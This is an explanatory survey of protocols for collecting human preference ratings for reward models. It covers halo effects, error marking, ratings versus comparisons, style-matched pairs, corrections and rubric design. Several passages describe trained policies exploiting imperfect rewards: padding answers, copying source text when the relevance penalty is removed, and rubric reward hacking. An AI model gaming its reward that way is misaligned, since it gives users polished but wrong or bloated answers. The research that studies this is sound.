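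When workers rated every attribute at once, each worker's scores for the same text became more alike. The variance among those scores fell by 37% for reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and by 28% for profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404). Average scores barely changed, so workers had not simply become more generous.

Some of the drop has other causes. Workers who rated everything at once also used the middle of the scale more, and the variance between their scores for different texts fell by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. Scores given on different days also vary for reasons unrelated to the text, such as mood. The halo effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the raw figures suggest. Factual accuracy wasn't one of the criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good style raises scores for correctness.

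The direct remedy is to collect each criterion in a separate task, but that costs more. Ito and Kashima instead tried to remove the effect afterwards with a statistical model of how ratings arise. Their baseline model treats each rating as a sum, plus random error:

rating = quality of the text + its strength on this criterion + the rater's leniency + the usual level for this criterion

Their revised model replaces quality and leniency with a new term, the rater's impression of that particular text:

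rating = this rater's impression of this text + its strength on this criterion + the usual level for this criterion

The model assumes that a rater's impression of a text is the same for all five criteria and varies around the text's quality plus the rater's leniency. If one rater scores a text high on every criterion and the others don't, the model can attribute the high scores to that rater's impression. Another version also assumes that a rater is equally erratic on every criterion.

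The researchers took the average of 100 single-criterion ratings as the true score and tested how well the models could recover it from the ratings of five to ten workers who had rated all the criteria at once. The version with both changes was better at recovering the general quality of the reviews. With ten workers, its correlation with the true score was 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the baseline. But results for individual criteria were inconsistent. The correlation for the writing style of reviews fell from 0.52 to 0.33 with five workers, and the correlation for the coherence of profiles fell from 0.67 to 0.34 with six.

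This makes the correction a poor fit for attribute ratings, which are meant to get each criterion right. It also can't remove an impression that most raters share. If a confident tone impresses nearly all of them, the model has few dissenting ratings to learn from and will count the effect as quality.

### Marking the errors themselves

A rater who has to point to an error can't rely on a general impression so easily. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to highlight the faulty parts of an answer. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from a set of supplied passages. Raters looked for three kinds of error:

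- Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers recorded for each clause.
- Claims that the passages contradicted or did not support, recorded for each sentence.
- Missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole.

The procedure targets the biases toward verbosity and confidence by having raters mark padding as a separate kind of error and check assertive sentences against the passages like any others. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question. Raters agreed more about each kind of error than about which of two answers was better, although they seldom marked exactly the same words.

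Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives each clause +1 if it detects no relevance error and −1 if it does, and the factuality model scores each sentence the same way for factual errors. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. The researchers added the scores using weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

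These weights can reward irrelevant text. A sentence with one clause that is true but irrelevant loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, so it adds 0.2 to the reward. The trained policy did not exploit this much, since its answers were only about 5% longer than those of the model it started from.

The relevance model was essential to that result. When the researchers left it out, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages, and its answers became 76% longer than with all three models. Completeness on its own favours longer answers, so the scoring also needs something that discourages length. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. The shorter answers were more relevant but less factual and less complete, so setting the weights to discourage length can reduce accuracy.

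For comparison, the researchers trained another policy on the same raters' overall preferences. It produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model, while the policy trained on marked errors did better on all three kinds of error. Overall quality was close. In 200 pairs, raters preferred the policy trained on marked errors 61 times and the one trained on preferences 49 times, and called the rest ties.

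Raters who mark errors can still disagree about what counts as padding. The relevance model matched the raters' labels only about 70% of the time. The researchers inspected 20 of its mistakes, and in all of them the disputed text was background information, which some raters accept as helpful and others mark as irrelevant. The method also depends on giving raters source passages. Without them, a rater may highlight only the sentences that sound wrong and miss errors that are stated confidently.

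### Ratings or comparisons

Raters can score answers one at a time or choose between two, and the format can change which answer wins. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers. They treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one and checked whether raters also chose it in the direct comparison. For human raters, the two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 cases.

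That figure overstates how often raters reversed themselves. It includes every case in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and ties are common when most answers score between 5 and 7 out of 7. Raters also disagreed with one another in the comparisons, where a fourth rater matched the verdict of the first three only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie on just one side counted as half a match.

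To explain the disagreement, Bansal and colleagues report that raters tended to give higher scores to answers that packed more information into their length, but to prefer the more accurate answer when they saw two together. This is probably because two answers side by side can contradict each other, which alerts the rater that one of them must be wrong. That would be an advantage of comparisons, but the evidence for it is a qualitative reading of examples. Preferred and rejected answers in the comparisons did not differ in average length, but the researchers had capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

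Their second finding matters for testing any new protocol. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5 because the human data was too small, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared answers, those picked by the comparison-trained model beat the original model's by 11.2 points, and those picked by the ratings-trained model beat them by 5.3. When people rated answers instead, the margins were 4 and 5 points, respectively. An evaluation that uses the same format as the training data can therefore make a protocol look better than it is.

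In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found much less conflict between the formats. Their raters scored both answers on the five attributes, then chose between them on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better", with no option for a tie. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This is partly because the same people gave both judgments in one sitting and may have kept their choice consistent with the scores they had just given. The comparison still added information, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

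The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data, with these results on RewardBench:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons | 93.7 |

The first three differ too little to rank. Combining the formats seems to help slightly. Predicting all five attributes brought no overall gain over predicting helpfulness alone, though it scored higher on the hardest chat questions (85.5 versus 84.2). Since RewardBench doesn't isolate length bias, the table can't show whether the extra attributes made the model less sensitive to padding.

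### Attributes since HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's next preference dataset, dropped attribute scores. It collected 40,476 comparisons on the same scale of preference strength, each with a justification of one or two sentences. The main change was in who rated and how. People with relevant degrees rated answers to science questions, and people who had worked as software engineers rated answers to coding questions. Raters could search the web to check claims but could not use language models.

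Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the previous best. RM-Bench is harder than RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues had stopped using because leading models scored above 95% on it and some of its pairs contain clues to the right answer. In its mathematics questions, for instance, right and wrong answers present their final result in different formats. Such clues are another reason not to read much into the jump from 66.1 to 88.8.

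Experts with a search engine should catch more confidently stated mistakes than generalists without one. But the data has no verbosity score, so a developer who wants to penalise length has to measure it another way.

The five attributes remain in use, although the scores now often come from a language model. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions and predict how GPT-5.4 would score the answers on all five. The answer-quality part of their reward is the unweighted average of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores. The model has to predict its verbosity score accurately but is neither rewarded nor penalized for being verbose, so if GPT-5.4 gives long answers extra credit for helpfulness, nothing in the reward offsets it.

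## Judging style and correctness separately

A rater who scores correctness and style in one sitting may let one judgment influence the other. To prevent this without relying on the rater's discipline, some protocols collect the two judgments in separate tasks, show raters answers written in the same style, or have raters correct an answer's errors instead of choosing between answers. All three methods assume that an answer's style can change without changing its substance.

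### Separate tasks

In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) tested whether people score criteria more independently of each other when each task covers only one. Crowdworkers judged 100 short texts from each of three systems, which had written them from lists of facts. They scored informativeness (whether the text gives all the useful information in the list), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and overall quality (grammar, fluency and content). In one set-up, workers judged all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and workers who judged naturalness did not see the list of facts.

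The table shows how strongly the scores correlated. In RankME, the researchers' own method, workers rank competing texts and score them relative to a reference text.

| Criteria | Scale | Single task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and quality | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point | 0.00 | 0.54 |
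| Informativeness and quality | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Having raters judge naturalness, informativeness and quality in separate tasks removed the link between naturalness and quality and strengthened the one between informativeness and quality. On the six-point scale, quality ratings followed naturalness in the single task and informativeness in the separate tasks. This is a step in the right direction for a developer worried about polished but wrong answers.

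Workers also agreed with each other more. With RankME, their agreement on quality rose from 0.10 to 0.68. On the six-point scale, workers barely agreed on quality in the single task (0.02), yet their quality scores still correlated with naturalness at 0.54. Much of that correlation probably came from each worker's own impression of a text, as the halo effect would predict.

The experiment can't show how much of the change came from separating the tasks, because it also hid the facts from workers who judged naturalness. Novikova and colleagues suggest that informativeness and quality stayed linked because workers saw the facts in both tasks. If so, what raters see may matter as much as how many questions a task contains. A developer can hide the user's question from raters who judge style, but raters who judge correctness are still exposed to the answer's tone because they have to read it.

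The main drawback is the extra reading, since a text judged by three workers on three criteria needs nine readings instead of three. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), which describes a larger competition between such systems, reports 4,239 rankings for naturalness and another 2,979 for quality, each covering five systems.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language, but their human raters answered all of them on one screen. The researchers had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Half the versions were about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. The judges were GPT-4, 377 crowdworkers, and 20 people with postgraduate degrees, whom the paper calls experts.

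Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated version should win about 64% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge and question | Correct, 50 words | One minor error, 100 words | Several minor errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, overall | 970 | 1074 | 1032 |
| Crowdworkers, accuracy | 963 | 1026 | 1036 |
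| Experts, overall | 1029 | 1137 | 1024 |
| Experts, accuracy | 1040 | 1090 | 1044 |
| GPT-4, overall | 1096 | 1415 | 1206 |
| GPT-4, accuracy, asked with the other two questions | 1146 | 1221 | 1054 |
| GPT-4, accuracy, asked alone | 1158 | 1120 | 993 |

Even when asked only about accuracy, crowdworkers rated long answers with errors above short correct ones. In the overall comparison, they also preferred long answers with several major errors (1025) to short correct ones. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Experts did better on major errors but still rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one, even for accuracy. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

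Only GPT-4 answered the accuracy question both alone and alongside the other questions. It put the short correct answer first only when it judged accuracy alone, so Wu and Aji suspected that criteria influence each other when a judge considers them together. This result supports using a separate task for each criterion, but the judge was a language model from 2023. For people, the study shows only that a separate question is not enough. Crowdworkers who don't check facts would still judge accuracy mostly by how an answer looks, even in a separate task.

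### Answers that share a style

A developer can give raters two answers in the same style instead of asking them to ignore style. The simplest way is to generate several answers to a prompt and pair two of similar length, so that neither can win by being longer. This can even put padded answers at a disadvantage, because an answer that spends half its words on repetition has less room for content than the other. The method requires generating extra answers and discarding those without a match.

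Matching answers in tone or formatting usually means rewriting them. For RM-Bench, a language model rewrites each detailed, formatted answer once as detailed plain text and once as a short answer (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs, three of which match in style. RM-Bench tests reward models, but a protocol could show the matched pairs to raters and use the other six to measure how much style sways them.

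Researchers have already used rewriting with human judges. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas from people and from an AI system without knowing which was which. The organisers first standardised the format and style of every idea. Reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel, and the standardisation makes polish a less likely explanation. Because the organisers standardised every idea, the study doesn't show how much bias this removed.

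An option that takes less work is to mask the stylistic words. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) proposes this for raters who judge whether two texts have the same content, because raters told to ignore style may disagree about which words are stylistic. A fixed list of words removes that disagreement, but whoever writes the list still has to decide whether a word like "probably" is stylistic.

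Rewriting also has side effects. *RATE* (2024) detects them by having a language model change one feature of an answer and then change it back. If the model had altered nothing else, reward scores would return to their original values, but they don't, because the rewrites also change things like grammar or tone. A protocol should therefore rewrite both answers in a pair, so that both have the side effects.

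Someone also has to check that changing an answer's style hasn't changed its facts. Wu and Aji reviewed all their answers by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors they had asked for. Automatic checks take less work but can miss small changes in meaning. *DocReward* (2025), which concerns the layout and style of Word documents, keeps a reworked document only if it is within 20 words of the original's length and its wording overlaps almost completely. These limits are reasonable for layout, but changing "may cause" to "causes" would barely affect either measure.

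As with counterfactual pairs, hedges are the hardest thing to rewrite safely because they are part of the claim. Suppose one answer correctly says a bridge opened in 1932 and another says it probably opened in 1934. Removing "probably" makes the second answer state a wrong date as fact, while adding it to the first makes a well-established date look doubtful. Either way, the rater can no longer judge whether the original answer's confidence was justified.

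Rewriting answers in a neutral tone may also fail to stop the reward model from learning to prefer confidence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. If a developer paired emphatic and hedged answers at random, and they were right at those rates, the emphatic answer would be the right one in about 71% of the pairs where only one was right. Raters who saw only the neutral versions and judged them perfectly would still choose the originally emphatic answer that often in those pairs.

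If the developer then trains the reward model on the original wording, the model can learn that confidence predicts a win, even though no rater was biased. Confidence is a useful clue until the policy learns to sound confident without being right more often. Training on the rewritten text avoids this, but then the reward model's training data has no hedges, and it may score them unpredictably. It may be better to have raters check the facts first, then read the original wording and judge whether its confidence fits the evidence, although this adds another task for every answer.

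### Corrections instead of choices

Another way to get two answers in the same style is to have a rater fix the errors in an existing answer. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. They share nearly all their wording, so they should differ little in length and tone.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, applied this method to models that answer questions about images. These models often describe things that aren't there, such as people in an empty street. The researchers argue that the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer has three parts: people's real preferences, features that happen to occur alongside those preferences, and random variation in wording. An ordinary comparison mixes all three, but a corrected answer should differ from the original mostly in what people really prefer.

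Annotators corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words after correction, with 2.65 corrected passages each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Yu and colleagues then trained the policy directly on the pairs. Ordinary training of this kind counts every word equally, so a few corrected words could get lost among the unchanged ones. They therefore gave corrected words five times the weight:

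score = (log probability of unchanged words + 5 × log probability of corrected words) / (number of unchanged words + 5 × number of corrected words)

The division keeps longer answers from scoring higher just because they have more words.

In a human check of 146 answers, the share with at least one invented detail fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Training the model on an existing set of questions about images alone lowered the share to 65.1%, so the corrections account for about half the improvement. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, since the share was 57.5% without it.

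Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, and invented details declined more slowly than with corrections. A model trained on 200 corrections did about as well as one trained on roughly ten times as many rankings. This suggests that corrections are more efficient, but the two datasets came from different projects, so the feedback format may not be the only reason.

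The method works well for images because the annotator can see the evidence. Annotators correcting a text answer need a source or enough knowledge to spot the errors, and any error they miss stays in both versions. A model also doesn't learn to avoid padding from these corrections, because both versions contain the same padding.

The edits can also introduce a surface cue. If annotators usually fix unsupported claims by deleting them or adding "probably", the chosen answers will tend to be shorter or more hedged. Annotators who are free to improve the writing will change its style too. When expert writers edited AI-written text in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), about 65% of their edits replaced text, 25% deleted it and only 10% added any. A protocol meant to hold style constant has to limit annotators to correcting factual errors and then check whether the corrected answers differ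 in length or tone.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to long text answers based on a source document. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. The model that had written the answer, rather than the annotators, then revised the disliked passages one at a time. Each revision and the version before it formed a preference pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

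Highlighting added little work. Annotators needed 455 seconds to highlight passages in two answers and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds just to choose. They probably spent most of that time reading the two long answers.

When people compared the resulting policies, the one trained on step-by-step revisions had an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices had 1465. That gap implies that the first policy would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The gap is uncertain because it is based on 263 comparisons among seven models, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

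The experiment did not measure style bias, so the gain doesn't show that the revisions reduced it. An annotator could dislike a passage for its tone or for an error, and the model could then rewrite more than the highlighted words. No one confirmed that each revision was an improvement, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse because their style or goals no longer fit together. The stricter rule in RLHF-V is better suited to reducing bias, though it requires more of the annotator.

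Developers would still need other data to teach good writing. In a small study of grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared rewritten sentences with versions that were not rewrites. When the annotators reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time.

### Whether style and substance come apart

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that length shouldn't be treated purely as a bias, because someone who asks for a simple explanation of a topic may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short one.

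Researchers trained reward models on 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. One correction for length bias balanced the training data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. Another, called ODIN, trained separate outputs for quality and length, then discarded the length output.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failures when raters chose the longer answer | Failures when raters chose the shorter answer |
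|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced lengths | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs where raters chose the longer answer "length-sensitive", and failures on them more than doubled with balancing. The researchers sorted the pairs only by which answer won, not by what the prompt needed, so this increase doesn't show that balancing harmed prompts that call for length. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on these pairs and would always fail on the others. Making it rely less on length will therefore tend to increase failures on the length-sensitive pairs and reduce them on the rest, even if no prompt calls for a long answer.

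The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, but it is also ambiguous. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters. If they sometimes chose an answer because it was long, a reward model without that bias should disagree with them. To find out whether the model became worse at judging quality or only lost the bias, the researchers would need more careful judgments of the same pairs.

The loss in accuracy also varied across datasets. On conversations from Anthropic's dataset, balancing halved the correlation with length, from 0.66 to 0.32, and accuracy barely changed (63.4% to 63.3%). On technical questions from Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.2%. Longer technical answers may be better more often, for example because they include working code.

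The balanced reward model may have overcorrected for length. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 after training with the uncorrected reward model, and 125 after training with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the balanced model in 25% of comparisons and the one trained with the uncorrected model in 45%. GPT-4o may itself favour long answers, but merely removing the reward for length would not obviously make answers a third shorter than before training.

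These results come from correcting the reward model or its data after raters had made their choices, so they don't show that giving raters answers of equal length would have the same drawback.

A 2026 audit, also titled *Style over Substance*, found a more extreme case in human preferences between descriptions of emotions. A predictor that relied on which model had written each description, without seeing the descriptions or the recordings, matched the human choice 65.5% of the time. A text-based reward model that used ODIN to keep style out of its content score matched it 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Either the labels contained little information about content, or removing style also removed information about content. The predictor's success doesn't show which, because some models may write more accurate descriptions.

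Raters can reasonably treat style as separate from correctness for some features of an answer, but not for others. Removing a typo, a bold heading or a repeated sentence usually doesn't change what the answer claims. Extra detail is harder to classify, because some readers see padding where others see a useful explanation. Hedges are part of the content, so raters need to check them when they judge correctness.

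### When the two judgments conflict

When separate raters find answer A more accurate and answer B better written, someone has to decide which judgment counts for more, because a preference pair needs one winner. If the protocol asks for a single overall preference, each rater makes that decision privately. A confident tone is easier to notice than a wrong date, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters judge by whichever quality stands out when answers have a mix of strengths and weaknesses.

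Raters may also agree on separate qualities of a text but not on an overall judgment. In a small study in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), people compared two texts written to match a particular style. Their agreement was 0.779 on which text had better content and 0.641 on which matched the style better, but low on which would be more useful to edit.

Wu and Aji recommend keeping the scores separate because nobody knows which quality should take priority. Separate scores work for comparing models. In the E2E competition, for example, one system came first for naturalness and another for quality, and a reader can choose between them. Training a policy usually requires a single reward, so the developer has to decide how to prioritize the qualities.

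Discarding pairs on which the style and correctness judgments conflict makes the labels look cleaner but the bias harder to remove, because those pairs separate the two qualities. In every remaining pair where the answers differ on both, the more accurate answer is also the better written one, so a reward model can't learn from the label which quality determined the preference.

Another option is to let correctness decide and use style only to break ties. This would stop a polished but wrong answer from beating a correct one, provided the raters caught the error. But it treats an invented name in a list of stress tips the same as a wrong dose of medicine. Wu and Aji's experts preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one, which may be sensible for some questions. The rule works better if raters also record how serious each error is.

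A weighted sum, as in HelpSteer2, allows such trade-offs, but a high enough style score can outweigh an error. A fixed length penalty is simpler. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) exempts answers under 300 English words and requires overlong ones to be one level better on the preference scale to tie. Raters don't need to correct for length themselves, but a detailed guide receives the same penalty as a padded reply.

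Bu and colleagues instead let the importance of length depend on the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

Training pushes the quality score to be unrelated to length and the length score to follow length closely. Another part of the model predicts the weight from the prompt. This reward model reached 63.2% accuracy, one point above the uncorrected version, and its reward had almost no correlation with length (−0.02). With two other base models, it was slightly less accurate than the uncorrected version but more accurate than both other corrections.

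The weight comes from the same raters' choices, so it reflects where they reward length, which may not be where length is useful. If raters favour long answers to legal questions because those answers look thorough, the model will learn to reward length on legal questions.

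## Guidelines and rubrics for raters

Written guidance can influence how raters weigh accuracy against style, even when each rater gives only one overall preference. The guidance can be a sentence of general advice, an order of priority, or a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring an answer). More specific guidance leaves less to the raters' judgment, so the labels depend more on the judgment of whoever wrote it.

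### Advice, priorities and criteria

A general instruction such as "do not reward length" requires raters to notice how much an answer's length impressed them and disregard that impression. It is meant to reduce the weight they give a surface cue, and it provides no new knowledge.

Raters don't know how large their own bias is, so someone who tries to compensate for it may mark down a long answer whose detail is useful, or may start relying on a different cue. Penalising length during training can cause a similar problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, the penalty made a language model's answers shorter but also overconfident. There seems to be no published experiment comparing the choices of raters who were told to ignore length with those of raters who weren't.

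It probably helps to describe the fault to raters, in this case verbosity, instead of the cue, which is length. Ouyang and colleagues did this in their 2022 guidelines for InstructGPT, where they told raters that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling and does not repeat information from the question.

Guidelines can rank the qualities of a good answer so that raters know which to favor when they conflict. The InstructGPT guidelines ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Raters could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice.

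This rule reduces the influence of style only when the rater has noticed an error. In the earlier example about whether Rome or New York is further north, suppose 40% of raters know that New York is wrong and always choose Rome. The rest see no difference in quality and judge by tone, so they choose Rome 18% of the time. Raters then choose Rome in only 51% of comparisons, even though they all follow the rule.

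Ouyang and colleagues also used this order only for their final evaluations. The instructions for labelling the training data put helpfulness first, so the InstructGPT reward model learned from judgments made under nearly the opposite priority.

Criteria written for one prompt can help more than general guidelines. If the rubric includes "says that Rome is further north", a rater who doesn't know the geography can still score both answers correctly. Tone also has less influence, because the rater is looking for a particular statement rather than forming an impression. But someone who knows the answer has to write criteria for every prompt, and answers get no credit for good qualities the writer forgot to include.

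Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) took an early step toward narrower judgments in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, such as not pretending to be human, and asked raters about each rule separately. The rules were the same for every conversation, so they could not specify which facts a good answer should contain. Raters also chose the response they preferred overall, so a bias toward length or tone could still enter the data.

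### What a change of wording can do

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on the question raters answer, the training they receive and the information they see. Participants judged routes in a simulated delivery task, not chatbot answers. A van moves around a grid, losing a point per move, gaining points for coins and earning 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, then chose between two short stretches of driving.

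Participants can sensibly choose by counting the points the van has scored so far or by judging how good its decisions were, given where they leave it. A van that has scored few points but is close to its destination rates badly by the first method and well by the second. An RLHF algorithm has to be designed around the assumption that people use one of these methods, and the researchers tried to get participants to use that one.

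The table shows how often participants' choices matched the intended method, first in the control group and then after the change.

| Change to the protocol | Intended method: points so far | Intended method: quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| New question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training and a matching question | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| The same training, then a different task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
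| Showing the relevant figures for each route | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

The control group in the wording experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved choices about ten percentage points toward counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect, perhaps because most people were already judging the decisions.

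A new question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the task that involved chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a question to make participants consider how well each route had turned out, but it significantly increased how often they judged the decisions instead. Developers should therefore test a rewritten question before collecting a whole dataset.

These effects are uncertain because only nine people answered each version of the question in the main wording experiment. The significance tests treat their roughly 430 choices per version as separate observations, which overstates the certainty of the result. The gains from training were larger, though each group had only ten people, compared with about 40 in each group that saw extra figures.

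In training, participants learned to calculate the relevant score, practised on 18 pairs with feedback on 12 of them, and learned which ways of choosing were wrong. They could then apply a rule that they didn't fully accept. Those trained to count points rated their agreement with the method at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained to judge decisions. This is mildly encouraging for guidelines about length, because a rater who likes long answers may still be able to follow them.

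However, following instructions more closely did not always produce better data. The reward functions learned from the choices of people trained to count points did comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a technical problem in recovering rewards from that kind of choice.

It is hard to say how large the effects would be for chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could calculate which route was better under each method and show participants the figures, but no one can calculate the quality of an essay this way. They also note that most language model training concerns single answers, where the distinction between the two methods largely disappears. The experiments show that wording and training can change people's choices while their goals stay the same, but not that an instruction about length or tone would work.

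### Checklists and agreement

*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged chatbot answers with and without prompt-specific criteria. A language model turned each user's instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators rose from 0.194 without the checklist to 0.256 with it.

Agreement did improve, but only slightly, and it was still low. The improvement also doesn't show that raters became more accurate. If a checklist rewards padding, raters who follow it will agree with each other more and share a bias toward it.

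Cook and colleagues also tested language models as judges. When a model answered the checklist questions, its judgments exactly matched human preferences 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% when it gave a score directly, though those preferences may be biased.

People can also write the criteria themselves. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students in computer science wrote several criteria for each prompt, then independently judged pairs of answers by one criterion at a time, with ties allowed. Different criteria can favor different answers. For example, one answer may be easier for a beginner to follow while the other gives more precise figures, and the raters don't have to decide which matters more.

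Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. This removed more than a third of the items, even though the same people wrote and applied the criteria. The final set has 3,725 pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The team did not compare these judgments with ones made without criteria, so the dataset is better evidence of the method's difficulty than of its benefit.

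For the larger training set, GPT-4o looked at two answers and wrote a criterion that favoured one of them. This helps teach a reward model to follow different criteria, but it would be a poor way to remove bias. A writer who has already seen the answers can find a respectable reason to prefer either one, including "gives a more thorough explanation" for the longer one. A protocol meant to reduce bias should set the criteria before anyone sees the answers.

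### How a rubric can reward padding

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan. A concise answer covers the first aid in about 60 words. A padded answer takes 400 words to give the same advice, some background and a closing paragraph on kitchen fires. It also recommends finishing with an ice pack, which can damage burned skin. The answers and the rubric are invented for illustration.

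Each criterion is worth one point.

| Criterion | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a time of about 20 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Says to take off rings or watches near the burn | 1 | 1 |
| Says to cover it with cling film or a clean dressing | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions painkillers | 1 | 1 |
| Explains when to get medical help | 1 | 1 |
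| Describes the different degrees of burn | 0 | 1 |
| Describes how skin heals | 0 | 1 |
| Lists common causes of kitchen burns | 0 | 1 |
| States that it is not a substitute for medical advice | 0 | 1 |

The padded answer wrongly wins by 10 points to 6, even if the rater applies all ten criteria perfectly. Each criterion is defensible by itself, but they all reward something for being present, so even a bad sentence can't lose points.

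The obvious repair is to add criteria for things that should be absent. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to score the two kinds together:

score = (weight of presence criteria met + weight of absence criteria respected) / total weight

Adding two one-point criteria, "contains no incorrect advice" and "contains nothing irrelevant", is not enough here. The padded answer fails both and still wins by 10 points to 8, because it gains more points from its four extra pieces of content than it loses for its two faults.

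Under the rule for choosing larger weights in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), an answer that violates an absence criterion should lose at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more presence criteria, and a criterion about whether anyone can trust the answer may deserve several times the highest ordinary weight. The padded answer gained four points from its extra content, so the example below gives the error criterion a weight of 5 and leaves irrelevance at 1.

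| Rubric | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten presence criteria | 60% | 100% |
| With two absence criteria worth 1 each | 67% | 83% |
| With the error criterion worth 5 | 75% | 63% |
| The same rubric, after removing the ice-pack advice | 75% | 94% |
| The same, without the last four presence criteria | 100% | 92% |

The heavier weight penalises the dangerous advice but does little about the padding, so the padded answer easily wins again once it no longer mentions ice. Whatever the penalty, the developer has to decide whether the user needs the background information, and either delete the four criteria that reward it so that the concise answer wins, or keep them and accept the longer answer.

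The error criterion also works only if the rater notices the error. A rater who doesn't know that ice is harmful will give the padded answer 94% even with the ice pack included. In this respect, absence criteria are harder to apply than presence criteria. A rater can check "gives a time of about 20 minutes" by finding one statement, but checking "contains no incorrect advice" requires verifying the whole answer, which takes longer for longer answers. "Does not recommend ice" would be much easier to check, but the rubric writer would have to predict that mistake.

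### What real rubrics reward

Real rubrics resemble the flawed one in the example. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The remainder fitted neither group. A language model sorted the criteria, so these shares are approximate.

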